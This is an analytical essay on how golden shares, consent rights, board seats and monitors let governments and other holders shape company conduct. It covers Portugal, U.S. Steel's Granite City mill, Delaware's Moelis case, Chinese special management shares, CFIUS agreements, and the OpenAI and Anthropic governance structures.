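EU law permits special rights like Portugal's only under strict conditions. In *Commission v Portugal*, the court reasoned that investors from other member states may stay away if the state has more influence over management than its shareholding justifies, and that the prospect of the state refusing important decisions can lower the value of the shares. A government may defend such a right on grounds such as public security, but it must show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat, set precise criteria that investors can know in advance, go no further than necessary and let courts review its decisions. Portugal lost largely because its law set no specific conditions for using the rights. In 2002, Belgium successfully defended its special rights in two energy companies. The minister had to meet short deadlines and give reasons, and courts could review the decisions.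 The Netherlands lost in 2006 over its special share in the postal company TPG. The court accepted that a government may want to protect the universal postal service, but the Dutch veto wasn't limited to that service.

These rules could explain part of the pattern in the table, because European texts partly reflect what lawyers thought they could defend. A threshold of 25% of a business gives investors a clear criterion, whereas a government would have had trouble defending a veto over "any decision affecting the quality of service". EU law is probably not the whole explanation, since the charters of Ziel and Creative Action Network also list sales, liquidations and charter changes, and they come from Delaware, where EU law doesn't apply.

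### Refusals that leave no record

Suppose 20 foreign companies want to buy a defense manufacturer over 30 years. Fifteen read its articles of association and never approach it, four ask the minister privately and give up, and one makes a public bid that the government vetoes. A list of vetoes would include only that bid, although the share stopped all 20 purchases.

When the holder of a veto share privately gives consent in exchange for better conduct, the trade can be just as hard to see, because neither side has much reason to publish it. So the small number of known vetoes over conduct is weak evidence that veto shares never influence conduct.

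The texts are better evidence, because they have to include a right whether or not anyone uses it. But six arrangements are a small sample, and four of them come from the British government. They support the claim that drafters usually list events, but they don't show how often holders have used their rights over those events to bargain over something else.

### Rights that come closer to conduct

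Some special rights do affect how a company works. The U.S. Steel share, which covers investment decisions, and the special management shares that Chinese authorities hold in internet companies go further than most of the shares in the table. Bauerle Danzman (2025), in *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?*, describes Brazil's share in the aircraft maker Embraer as a veto over takeovers and joint ventures, but the share also covers decisions about military programs.

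Whenever Rolls-Royce's chief executive isn't a British citizen, the company's articles require the board to set up a committee for UK matters that need security clearance, made up of the British directors who have that clearance. The most senior official responsible for the nuclear business must also be British during that time. These rules apply continuously, and Rolls-Royce can't remove them without the government's consent. They determine who may handle secret matters but can't ensure that those people do the work well.

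Portugal's rights were broader on paper. Shareholders couldn't approve Portugal Telecom's general aims or the basic principles of its policies if the state cast its special votes against them. But if the government had rejected new aims, the old ones would have stayed in place, and managers could have neglected either set without needing shareholder approval.

The Belgian rights reached further into management because they could cover decisions that shareholders would never vote on. Government representatives on the boards of the two energy companies had four working days to ask the minister to annul a decision they thought contrary to national energy policy. This depended on the government having people at the board meeting to hear about the decision, and it still required a decision that the minister could annul.

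OneWeb is the clearest exception among the six. The British government and Bharti, an Indian company, bought it out of bankruptcy in 2020. The government said it would have the final say over any future sale, and over other countries' access to OneWeb's technology on national security grounds. It kept its special share when OneWeb combined with the French satellite operator Eutelsat in 2023. A right to refuse access affects who benefits from the company's technology, which is much closer to daily operations than a veto over a sale of the company.

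Even so, the right works best when OneWeb has to decide whether to grant access. If a foreign ministry asks to use the network, OneWeb can put the request to the British government before signing a contract. But if OneWeb sells terminals to a distributor in one country and the distributor's customers take some across a border, OneWeb may never have decided to serve the second country. To stop the traffic, someone would have to monitor where the terminals are and disconnect the ones in the wrong place. No public refusal of access under the share is known, so there is little evidence of how the right works in practice.

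In 2024 EP Group, which the Czech businessman Daniel Křetínský controls, agreed to buy Royal Mail's parent company for about £3.6 billion. The government holds a golden share, so major changes to Royal Mail's ownership, head office or tax residence need its approval. Separately from the share, EP Group promised the government, among other things, to keep the universal postal service and to limit how much money it takes out of Royal Mail.

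Ofcom, the postal regulator, sets delivery targets for Royal Mail and can fine the company for missing them. In October 2025 it fined Royal Mail £21 million after only about 77% of first-class letters arrived on time in the 2024–25 financial year, compared with a target of 93%. The government couldn't use its golden share to remedy this, because late delivery isn't a decision that requires its consent.

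## The U.S. Steel share: a veto that reaches plants and investment

The US government can use its share in U.S. Steel to keep a mill open, which makes this share the hardest to reconcile with the view that a veto covers only changes of ownership. The British government, by comparison, can't use its Royal Mail share to address late letters.

The share came out of a national security review. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that examines foreign purchases of American businesses, reviewed the bid from Japan's Nippon Steel, and President Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025. President Trump reopened the case in April. His June order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (White House, 2025), keeps the purchase prohibited unless the companies sign a national security agreement and continue to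 comply with it. The deal closed on June 18.

The government and the companies have not published the full agreement. Its known terms include an $11 billion investment by Nippon Steel and a requirement to put US citizens on U.S. Steel's board and in key management posts, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*. The veto is in U.S. Steel's charter, which is public.

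### What the charter forbids without consent

Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, a hostile commentary, reproduces Article VI of the charter that U.S. Steel filed in June 2025. The company needs written consent for each act in this table.

| Act | End date or exceptions |
|---|---|
| Changing the charter | Changes that the security agreement provides for |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home outside the US | None |
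| Reducing, waiving or delaying a scheduled investment | Depends on the company getting its permits quickly |
| Closing, idling or selling Granite City Works, a mill in Illinois | Ends June 18, 2027; temporary idling and events outside the company's control |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | Ends June 18, 2035; same exceptions |
| Failing to follow the government's recommendations on trade actions | None |
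| Making a material purchase of a US business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers | None |
| Letting average spot prices over six months fall below 85% of a market index | None |
| Accepting direct financial aid from the Japanese government | Commercial-rate finance from state-linked lenders; aid for research in Japan |
| Cutting employees' base salary | Ends June 18, 2030 |
| Materially changing how the company sources raw materials and steel in the US | Changes meant to benefit the company, its operations or its customers |

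The items on the company's name, headquarters, legal home and purchases of competitors cover ordinary corporate events, but the investment item is more unusual. A veto alone couldn't make Alder Furniture buy new saws. U.S. Steel's charter, however, attaches a schedule of investments the company must make and requires the government's consent to reduce or delay them. Suppose the schedule includes a $1 billion mill upgrade for 2028 and the company wants to wait until 2030. If the government refuses, the company still has to build the upgrade on time. Someone still has to check that the money went into the right equipment, and a slow permit may excuse a delay.

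The item on trade actions goes further and works like a power to give orders. Trade actions are typically cases seeking government duties on unfairly priced imports. The company needs consent to depart from the government's recommendation, so it must either follow the recommendation or persuade the government to excuse it from doing so.

Prices look like continuous conduct, since they result from thousands of separate sales, but a charter can still subject them to a veto by setting a threshold. Under U.S. Steel's charter, if the index averaged $865 a short ton over six months, the company's average spot price for the same period could not fall below about $735 without consent. Spot sales made up only 24% of sales from its flat-rolled business in 2024 and 44% from its mini mills, according to S&P Global (2025). S&P Global analyst Ali Oktay said that existing contracts already limited how far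 below the market the company could sell. The clause therefore probably restricts U.S. Steel very little.

The sourcing item may restrict the company even less, because it exempts changes intended to benefit the company. Managers rarely change suppliers without intending some benefit, and the clause doesn't require the benefit to follow. The pay item covers only base salary, not overtime, bonuses or the number of people employed.

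*Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025) quotes the companies' summary of the share, which also lists a veto over the "transfer of production or jobs outside of the United States". Article VI of the June charter has no separate item for this. The ban on closing plants would cover shutting an American mill and opening one in Japan, but a veto over a gradual transfer of orders would need its own clause. That clause may be in the unpublished security agreement or in a later version of the charter. The June text was the fifth restated charter, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*, and by November the president was citing a sixth.

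### Whose consent the company needs

While Donald Trump is president, the company needs written consent from him or a person he designates. At any other time, it needs consent from the Treasury and Commerce departments. When asked why the arrangement changes under later presidents, the White House said the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is", according to the Associated Press article *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025). The charter doesn't support that answer, because it names Trump and gives later presidents no right of consent.

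Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who used to work at CFIUS, told S&P Global that one could argue the difference doesn't matter much, since the agencies report to the president anyway. The two departments will hold the veto for longer than Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, more than six years before the protection for most plants runs out.

The charter bars Trump from choosing a designee connected with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace U.S. Steel's management earlier in 2025. This clause protects the company's managers against a critic and has no obvious link to national security.

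David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who reviewed foreign investments, said the share's aims were in many ways not that different from what CFIUS often seeks by contract. One thing the share adds to the security agreement is a charter provision declaring any listed act without consent "null and void". This is a strong remedy if the company signs a contract to sell a mill, but a much weaker one if managers let a furnace go cold, because the government would still need a court order or some other form of pressure to make the company relight it.

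### Granite City in September 2025

Granite City Works, near St. Louis, rolls steel into sheet for products such as pipes and cars. U.S. Steel idled one of its blast furnaces in 2019 and the last working one in 2023. After that, the mill no longer made its own steel and depended on slabs from elsewhere.

In early September 2025, less than three months after the takeover, U.S. Steel told the roughly 800 workers at its Granite City mill that operations would stop in November. The company intended to process the mill's slabs at plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana instead. It said it would not lay off the workers or cut their pay.

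When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, learned of the plan, he called the chief executive, David Burritt. Lutnick said he wouldn't allow the mill to stop and that Trump would use the golden share, according to *Wall Street Journal* sources cited in *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025). The date of the call isn't public, but Lutnick was already discussing the intervention on CNBC on September 11. He called paying people at an idle mill "nonsense".

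On September 19, U.S. Steel reversed its decision. It said it would keep supplying slabs to Granite City "indefinitely" and had found a solution, which it did not describe. The next day, the local member of Congress, Nikki Budzinski, credited the reversal to pressure on the company.

On September 22, the White House said the administration had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025). U.S. Steel declined to discuss this. The United Steelworkers union, which represents the mill's workers, accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments, and the company replied that it was in full compliance.

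The plan may not have broken the charter. Stopping all slab processing sounds like idling the mill, but the charter allows "Temporary Idling", and keeping every worker on the payroll could have helped the company argue that it meant to restart. U.S. Steel said afterwards that its goal had been "to maintain flexibility". Because the company backed down, no court had to decide what the exception covers.

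### Was there a veto?

In January 2026 Burritt denied that the president had vetoed the decision. He said there was "nothing in this golden share that prevents us from doing what we want", according to CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. But in the same interview he accepted that the company would need approval to close a plant.

Lutnick's account in June 2026 was vaguer. In CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*, a reporter asked whether the government had exercised the share in the past year and, if not, whether it had indirectly affected any decisions. Lutnick replied, "A little bit," which could answer either half of the question. He described informal talks in which officials encourage the company to grow instead of cutting, and summed up the government's approach as "noses in, fingers out".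 He also indicated that the government hadn't needed to use the share because the two sides had mostly agreed.

The *Harvard Law Review* article treats Granite City as a case in which the administration used its veto. Whether this is right depends partly on what counts as a veto. The charter forbids the listed acts unless the company has written consent, so the holder can block them without issuing a refusal. None of the public accounts mentions a request for consent. Burritt could therefore be right that Trump never formally vetoed anything, even if the White House is right that its threat stopped the plan.

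Both men also had reasons to describe the episode as they did. The administration wanted credit for saving 800 jobs, while Burritt wanted to show that he still ran the company. The timing favors the White House's account, because U.S. Steel had announced a closing date and then dropped it soon after Lutnick's call, without giving a business reason.

Stronger demand for steel could have saved the mill eventually. Burritt said in January that the company had restarted a blast furnace at Granite City because customers wanted more steel. If demand was already rising in September, the company may have found it easier to back down. But the restart isn't good evidence of what the veto can do, because the charter doesn't require U.S. Steel to restart a furnace it had shut down two years before the government received its share.

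If the threat did change the decision, the share gave the government both formal and real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms. In that case, the government got its way with a phone call and may never have had to put anything in writing.

### A director and a designee

When Lutnick made his call, the government had not yet filled the board seat that came with the share. Trump filled it on November 20, five months after the takeover. *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the Class G director, a title taken from the class of stock that contains the golden share. The letter also made William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, the president's designee for the consent rights. Each appointment lasts as long as the appointee works for the US government, unless Trump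 decides otherwise.

Kimmitt can give or refuse consent when the company wants to do something on the list. Shapiro can attend board meetings and hear about plans before the company announces them, including plans that don't need consent. In September Lutnick apparently had no director to tell him about Granite City, and by the time he learned of it the company was already telling its workers. A director might have told him while managers were still comparing options.

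Trump's letter says that the government "must closely monitor" U.S. Steel and its compliance with the agreement. A veto alone doesn't provide that monitoring, and even with one of the broadest vetoes on record, the government wanted somebody on the board. The right to appoint a director was part of the deal from the start, so this may not have been a lesson from Granite City. Still, U.S. Steel after November 2025 is no longer a test of a veto by itself.

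The seat also has limits, because a board doesn't discuss every production order. The companies had described the seat as one for an independent director, but Shapiro is a government employee. CBS News reported in June 2026 that a member of U.S. Steel's board reports directly to Lutnick. Reporting to Lutnick makes the seat a better source of information for the government, but it could put the director in a difficult position if the department's interests differ from those of the company he has a duty to serve.

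### The 2026 union talks

In the summer of 2026 the United Steelworkers negotiated new contracts with U.S. Steel and its rival Cleveland-Cliffs, in which the government has no golden share. The talks tested whether the U.S. Steel share would affect pay and job security beyond the listed actions it lets the government veto.

The union had opposed the takeover because it feared that Nippon Steel would move work from union mills in Pennsylvania to non-union plants in Arkansas. In June 2025 it said the golden share would not prevent this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations*. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026) also says the share doesn't stop the company from moving work to non-union plants inside the United States.

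Suppose a union mill ships 100,000 tons of sheet a month, and every month U.S. Steel sends 2% of the mill's remaining orders to Arkansas. After two years the mill would ship about 62,000 tons a month. It would need fewer workers, and U.S. Steel could have made the reduction by not replacing retirees. But the company would not have closed, idled or sold the mill, or cut anyone's base salary. None of the 24 monthly transfers would have required consent under Article VI unless it also changed the company's sourcing strategy or delayed a scheduled investment.

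Experts disagreed about how the share would affect the negotiations. Alvin Velazquez, a professor of labor law, said it gave the union leverage, because the union already had some job protections it would normally have to bargain for. He also called the share a "wild card" under a president who wasn't committed to supporting unions. Others expected the share to make the company more cautious about wages and health benefits. If business got worse, U.S. Steel would need the government's permission to cut investment, so it had less room to recover from an expensive contract.

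On July 23 U.S. Steel offered a five-year contract with an 18% wage increase. The old contract expired at the end of August without a deal, and the two sides extended its terms while they negotiated. In November they reached a tentative agreement covering more than 10,000 workers at 13 facilities. It includes $4.5 billion of capital investment at union-represented sites and commitments meant to keep those sites operating, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). The union had not yet scheduled a ratification vote.

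The union said the investment commitment gave its members more security than the national security agreement alone. Union leaders had a reason to praise a contract they were about to present to their members. Still, the commitment addresses the gap they had complained about, because it ties money to union sites, whereas the share protects plants whether or not their workers belong to a union. The $4.5 billion may overlap with the $11 billion Nippon Steel had already promised.

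It's hard to credit the golden share with this result, because Cleveland-Cliffs had also reached an agreement with the union a few days earlier. That agreement raised base wages by more than 18%, included protections on health insurance premiums and committed the company to invest in its facilities, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Cleveland-Cliffs, United Steelworkers reach agreement on labor contracts* (2026). The share may have influenced both deals, since the union could ask Cleveland-Cliffs to match protections already in place at U.S. Steel. A simpler explanation is that both companies wanted to avoid a strike.

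### Why a closure is easier to veto than a decline

Closing a mill is an operating decision, but the answers to most of the five questions suggest a veto can control it. Coverage is good because the charter names closures, though there is a dispute over temporary idling. Notice is good because a company can't secretly stop a mill with 800 workers. U.S. Steel announced the planned stop about two months ahead, which left time for a call and a change of plan.

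It also helped that the decision was reversible. Even if Lutnick had heard nothing until December, U.S. Steel could probably still have sent slabs to the mill and called the workers back, especially since it planned to keep paying them. Restarting would have cost money, but a late objection could still have achieved most of what the government wanted. If a decision can't be reversed, the veto holder has to know about it beforehand to prevent the harm.

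The default was also favorable, since a refusal kept a working mill running. Craig McKey, the president of the local union branch, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the workers needed the mill to have a secure future, which a refusal did not provide. If the government wanted to modernize Granite City as well as keep it open, it would have to rely on the investment schedule or find the money elsewhere.

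The veto's main weakness is that U.S. Steel can get around it by gradually reducing a mill's orders or by waiting. The protection for Granite City ends on June 18, 2027, about 21 months after the company reversed its decision. From the next day, the June 2025 charter would let the company close the mill without anyone's approval, even though the golden share has no end date.

The American government was in a stronger position to use its veto than Portugal had been over Vivo. Courts cannot review a president's finding that a foreign purchase threatens national security, and the *Harvard Law Review* article argues that most challenges to the share would fail. It also notes Bauerle Danzman's view that the government's options for enforcing the terms are "relatively weak". The dispute over Granite City didn't test those options, because U.S. Steel backed down. Saving 800 jobs there was a popular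 reason to intervene. A future official at Treasury or Commerce may be less willing to keep a mill open if it is losing money and the company has a good case for closing it.

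## Rights that have to be added before a shareholder reaches daily conduct

At U.S. Steel, the American government got a seat on the board as well as a veto over plant closures. Other governments, investors and founders have also gone beyond a basic veto. Some obtained consent rights over hiring and layoffs, while others appointed directors or sent in inspectors. These rights differ in what they let the holder see, start and stop.

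### Consent to hiring, closures and layoffs

The simplest addition is a longer list of acts that need consent, often in a contract between the company and one of its shareholders. Shobe and Shobe's *Contractual Control in Dual-Class Corporations* gives several examples. Spansion, a memory-chip maker, needed the consent of two shareholders, AMD and Fujitsu, before closing facilities or reducing its headcount. Deltek, a software company, could not borrow more than $10 million without an investment fund's consent. When Warner Music Group went public in 2020, its controlling shareholders kept a veto over hiring a chief executive, chief financial officer or general counsel.

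These clauses still only let the holder refuse proposals. A veto over the choice of chief executive probably has the widest effect, because that person makes or delegates thousands of later decisions, but the holder can only reject candidates until the company proposes one the holder accepts. The holder also sees little beyond the proposals the company has to submit.

### The Moelis case and section 122(18)

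Ken Moelis took his investment bank, Moelis & Company, public in 2014. His shares carried ten votes each and gave him 96.8% of all votes. He also signed an agreement with the company that required his consent for a long list of board decisions and let him nominate a majority of the directors as long as he kept about 4.46 million shares. He then sold most of his holding. By 2024 his remaining 4.5 million shares carried 5.9% of the company's economic rights and 38.7% of its votes, according to Shobe and Shobe, but he could still nominate most of the board.

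A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued in 2023. In February 2024, Vice Chancellor Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that the consent rights violated section 141(a), the rule that puts the board in charge. He found that they left the business "managed under the direction of Moelis, not the Board". He also struck down Moelis's rights over committee seats and board vacancies, but upheld Moelis's right to nominate directors, since any shareholder can propose candidates.

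Part of the problem was that the rights were written in a contract rather than the charter. Section 141(a) allows exceptions in the charter, and the court indicated that vetoes like these might be valid there. Changing a charter ordinarily takes a shareholder vote, whereas a board can sign a contract by itself.

Delaware's legislature responded to the ruling within months. Section 122(18) of the company statute, in force since August 1, 2024, lets a board grant a shareholder consent rights by contract. The company must receive something in return, and the contract can't contain a promise that would be unlawful in the charter. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* attributes the speed of the change to fierce public backlash to the ruling.

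The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling on January 20, 2026, because the fund had waited too long to sue, about nine years. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) explains that the court therefore never decided whether the consent rights were valid. It treated them as "voidable", meaning that a timely challenge might have succeeded.

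The Delaware Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner* on May 7, 2026. BRP, an insurance broker, had given its pre-IPO owners three consent rights in 2019, and a shareholder named Ruby Wagner challenged them more than three years later. She conceded that, after *Moelis*, her challenge to the clauses themselves came too late. She argued that she had also challenged how the owners applied them, but the court found that her complaint didn't allege that anyone had ever exercised a consent right.

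Wagner's suit still weakened the veto. After she filed it, BRP and the majority holder of the pre-flotation interests agreed that the company could act without consent if its independent directors unanimously decided, in good faith, that the act was best for the company and its stockholders. Wagner told the court that this change would remain in force even if she lost. The judges sent the case back so that the lower court could set a fee for any "modest benefit" her lawyers had achieved.

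With section 122(18) in force, a Delaware company can grant a veto over hiring or spending by contract with much less legal risk.

### Insiders' rights in 284 flotations

Shobe and Shobe studied how often founders and early investors obtain such rights in dual-class companies, which give insiders shares with extra votes. They started with American companies that went public on a major US exchange between 2000 and 2021 with a market value above $100 million, and excluded entities without an ordinary board, such as partnerships and trusts. They checked the remaining companies by hand and found 284 with high-vote shares. They then read the relevant parts of each prospectus, searched the rest for key terms and recorded the special rights insiders received.

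| Right given to insiders | Companies | Share of the 284 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing candidates for the board | 60 | 21% |
| Choosing members of board committees | 19 | 7% |
| Filling board seats their nominees leave | 18 | 6% |
| Vetoes over board decisions | 16 | 6% |
| Limits on the size of the board | 14 | 5% |
| At least one of these | 73 | 26% |

Insiders obtained rights to choose board candidates almost four times as often as vetoes, probably in part because a friendly director can influence any matter that reaches the board, including those nobody thought to list. Shobe and Shobe also point out that these rights can outlast an insider's majority of the votes, as they did at Moelis. They can even outlast the high-vote shares. At loanDepot, a mortgage company, the founder's extra votes were due to end five years after the flotation, but he could keep nominating two directors as long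 as he held 5% of the votes.

The study is a limited guide for governments or other outside shareholders. Founders often work at the company, and early investors may have known it for years, so they have less need for a separate right to information. Shobe and Shobe recorded information rights but did not count them as significant. The prospectuses show which rights insiders had when their companies went public, but not whether they used them.

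### China's 1% stakes

Chinese authorities hold what they call special management shares in several internet companies. These are small stakes, often 1%, that a state-backed investor takes in the company running the business inside China. They usually come with a seat on that company's board.

Weibo, a social media platform, is the better-documented case. Its listed parent is in the Cayman Islands and does business in China mostly through companies it controls by contract, which brought in 85.9% of its revenue in 2025. Four employees of Weibo or its parent company hold 99% of the main one, Weimeng, and a company called WangTouTongDa holds the remaining 1%. Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls WangTouTongDa "a third-party minority stake holder", which does not indicate its link to the state. Earlier Weibo filings gave more detail, listing its right to appoint one of Weimeng's three directors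 and its veto over certain matters related to content decisions.

A 1% shareholder would have almost no influence through ordinary votes. But the director can see what comes before Weimeng's board and raise the authorities' concerns there, and the veto can stop some decisions about content. These rights bear much more directly on Weibo's daily work than a veto over its sale would.

Public records establish less about ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Chinese registration records show that a state-backed company bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary in April 2021 and that Wu Shugang, a government official, became one of the subsidiary's three directors. The subsidiary holds licenses for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Wu also had a say in the subsidiary's strategy and senior appointments, and could choose the person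 in charge of censoring its content. TikTok says that the stake was necessary for a Chinese news license and doesn't affect its business outside China.

The stake is in a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance that doesn't own TikTok, so the registration records don't support some commentators' inference that Beijing runs TikTok. Beijing could still influence TikTok, since officials who can close ByteDance's business in China hardly need a share to pressure the whole group.

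It is hard to tell what the shares themselves achieve, because Chinese law already requires platforms to remove forbidden content, and the internet regulator can fine them or suspend their services. In the first 11 months of 2021, the regulator penalized Weibo 44 times, for a total of 14.3 million yuan, although a fund linked to the regulator had been behind the 1% stake since the previous year. The director and the veto evidently didn't prevent everything the regulator disliked, but they may have given it earlier information and a quicker way to complain.

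### Monitors under American security agreements

An American security agreement can regulate a company's conduct even if the government owns no shares. When CFIUS, the committee that reviewed the U.S. Steel takeover, has concerns about a foreign purchase, it can approve the deal on condition that the companies sign such an agreement. The terms vary and are mostly secret, but many agreements require the company to appoint a government-approved security officer, who works inside the company, controls access to sensitive systems and reports violations. Some agreements add an outside monitor, who follows compliance from month to month, or an auditor, who examines it at set times. The company pays for the monitor or auditor, and the government can usually reject the firm it chooses.

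These people can see things that never come up for a vote, such as who logged in to a database last night. If they find a breach, the government can negotiate a plan to repair it, ask a court for an order or impose a fine. For agreements signed since late December 2024, the maximum fine is at least $5 million and can be as high as the value of the transaction. In serious cases the government can also reopen its review of the purchase.

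T-Mobile signed an agreement of this kind in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint. According to CFIUS, T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021 and didn't report some incidents promptly, which delayed the government's response. In 2024 CFIUS announced that T-Mobile had paid a $60 million penalty. T-Mobile said technical problems after the merger had affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests.

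A veto share would not have helped here, because nobody at T-Mobile proposed letting outsiders see the data. The agreement held the company to a standard of conduct and let the government penalize it for falling short. But the penalty came about three years after the incidents, and the government relied partly on T-Mobile to report its own failures.

TikTok offered the US government a much more intrusive agreement in 2022. It would have put the app's American data in a separate subsidiary with government-approved directors, let the software company Oracle inspect the source code, and allowed the government to shut the service down in some circumstances. US officials rejected the offer. They later told a federal appeals court that the code had about two billion lines, that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years, and that the government lacked the resources to make sure TikTok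 complied. The officials were defending a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok, so they had a reason to stress these difficulties. But programmers change the code every day, so a three-year review would always be behind.

### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has some of the strongest rights in any of these arrangements. It chooses all the directors of the for-profit company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it.

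The conditions that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced in October 2025 also gave the committee access to information. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings as an observer, and the company must give him information on safety and security. The committee can review safety practices during a model's development. It can also require safeguards, which goes beyond a veto because it lets the committee order measures the company hasn't proposed.

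Jennings also required the for-profit company's directors to consider only its mission, not its shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. The Foundation had one year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, did not sit on the company's board. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of the Foundation's directors sat on both boards. This overlap gives the Foundation good access to information, but the directors who oversee the company are largely judging their own decisions.

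The restructuring was the main change before any public offering. It removed the limit on investors' profits and replaced the nonprofit's direct management of the business with the power to elect the people who manage it.

On November 17, 2023, before the restructuring, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had full formal authority over the company but little real authority.

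It is less clear whether the safety committee has ever stopped anything. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI has held back models since then, but it could have done so on its own initiative, so the delays aren't good evidence that the committee used its power.

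### Anthropic's trust before the public offering

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the prospectus for its public offering in October 2026. It has given an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect and remove a majority of its directors through a single Class T share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust has no financial interest in the company and generally can't vote on other shareholder matters.

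The trust doesn't approve budgets or releases, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds nothing in the prospectus that lets the trust directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Suppose Anthropic had seven directors, four of them chosen by the trust. If the trustees thought the company was neglecting safety, they could talk to those four or replace them, and the trust's four directors could then outvote the other three and dismiss Amodei. This is a powerful remedy for lasting neglect, but it's slow and clumsy if the trustees object only to a single decision due within days.

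The trustees also have to find out what the company is doing. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. That would probably cover a merger, but it would leave out much of a research team's ordinary work. The trustees must rely on directors and managers to tell them about the rest.

Before the offering, Anthropic added a second center of control, Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders. It will hold one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If every other shareholder voted for an independent safety audit and four founders opposed it, the proposal would fail by 50.1% to 49.9%. The founders can't use these votes to choose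 the trust's directors, but they control the election of the other directors.

The prospectus also covers the founders' departure. If fewer than three remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the Class F share without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has also planned for the possible end of the Class T stock, to keep "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The trust's power over the board may therefore not be permanent.

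Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee. It is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trust can still choose its own directors, so the appointment doesn't remove the check it provides. But a founder will help select candidates for the other seats, and the founders already control the votes for those seats.

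The trust used its power to appoint directors in 2025, when it chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. He is now the lead independent director. There is no publicly known case of the trust removing a director, and an appointment that management welcomes is weak evidence of what would happen in a dispute.

### When influence becomes responsibility

The table compares what these rights allow in practice.

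| Arrangement | See | Start | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual consent rights | Proposals that need consent | Nothing | Listed acts, such as layoffs |
| 1% stake in Weibo's operating company | Matters before its board | Proposals, with one vote in three | Certain content decisions |
| US security agreement | Records, systems and incident reports | Repairs after a breach | Conduct the agreement forbids, through fines or a court |
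| OpenAI Foundation and its committee | Safety information and board meetings | New directors and safety measures | Releases |
| Anthropic's trust | Notice of some major actions | A change in the board's majority | Nothing directly |

A holder with only consent rights can see and initiate the least. The other arrangements all rely on directors, monitors or committee members, who can learn about something before the company asks permission, or even if it never asks. These people also bring the holder closer to managing the company, which may change how the law treats the holder.

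A shareholder who votes against a merger can usually consider its own interests, but a director has to consider the company's. In 1992 the media company Pinelands agreed to let Disney choose four of its nine directors, according to Finley. Certain transactions needed either six votes or the support of all the independent directors. The other directors had only five votes, so Disney's four could often block a deal, but they had to justify their refusal as good for Pinelands. British Telecommunications avoided this problem at McCaw, where its directors could vote for a proposal as their duties required while British Telecommunications itself withheld consent under the contract.

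In Delaware, a holder that becomes a controlling stockholder also owes duties to the company and the other stockholders. Under a March 2025 amendment, a shareholder generally counts as controlling if it has most of the votes or can choose most of the board. A shareholder with at least a third of the votes can also count if it has enough power over management. A holder with one veto share and no ordinary votes would normally not qualify. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust both appear to qualify, because each chooses most of its company's board. The amendment protects controlling stockholders from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

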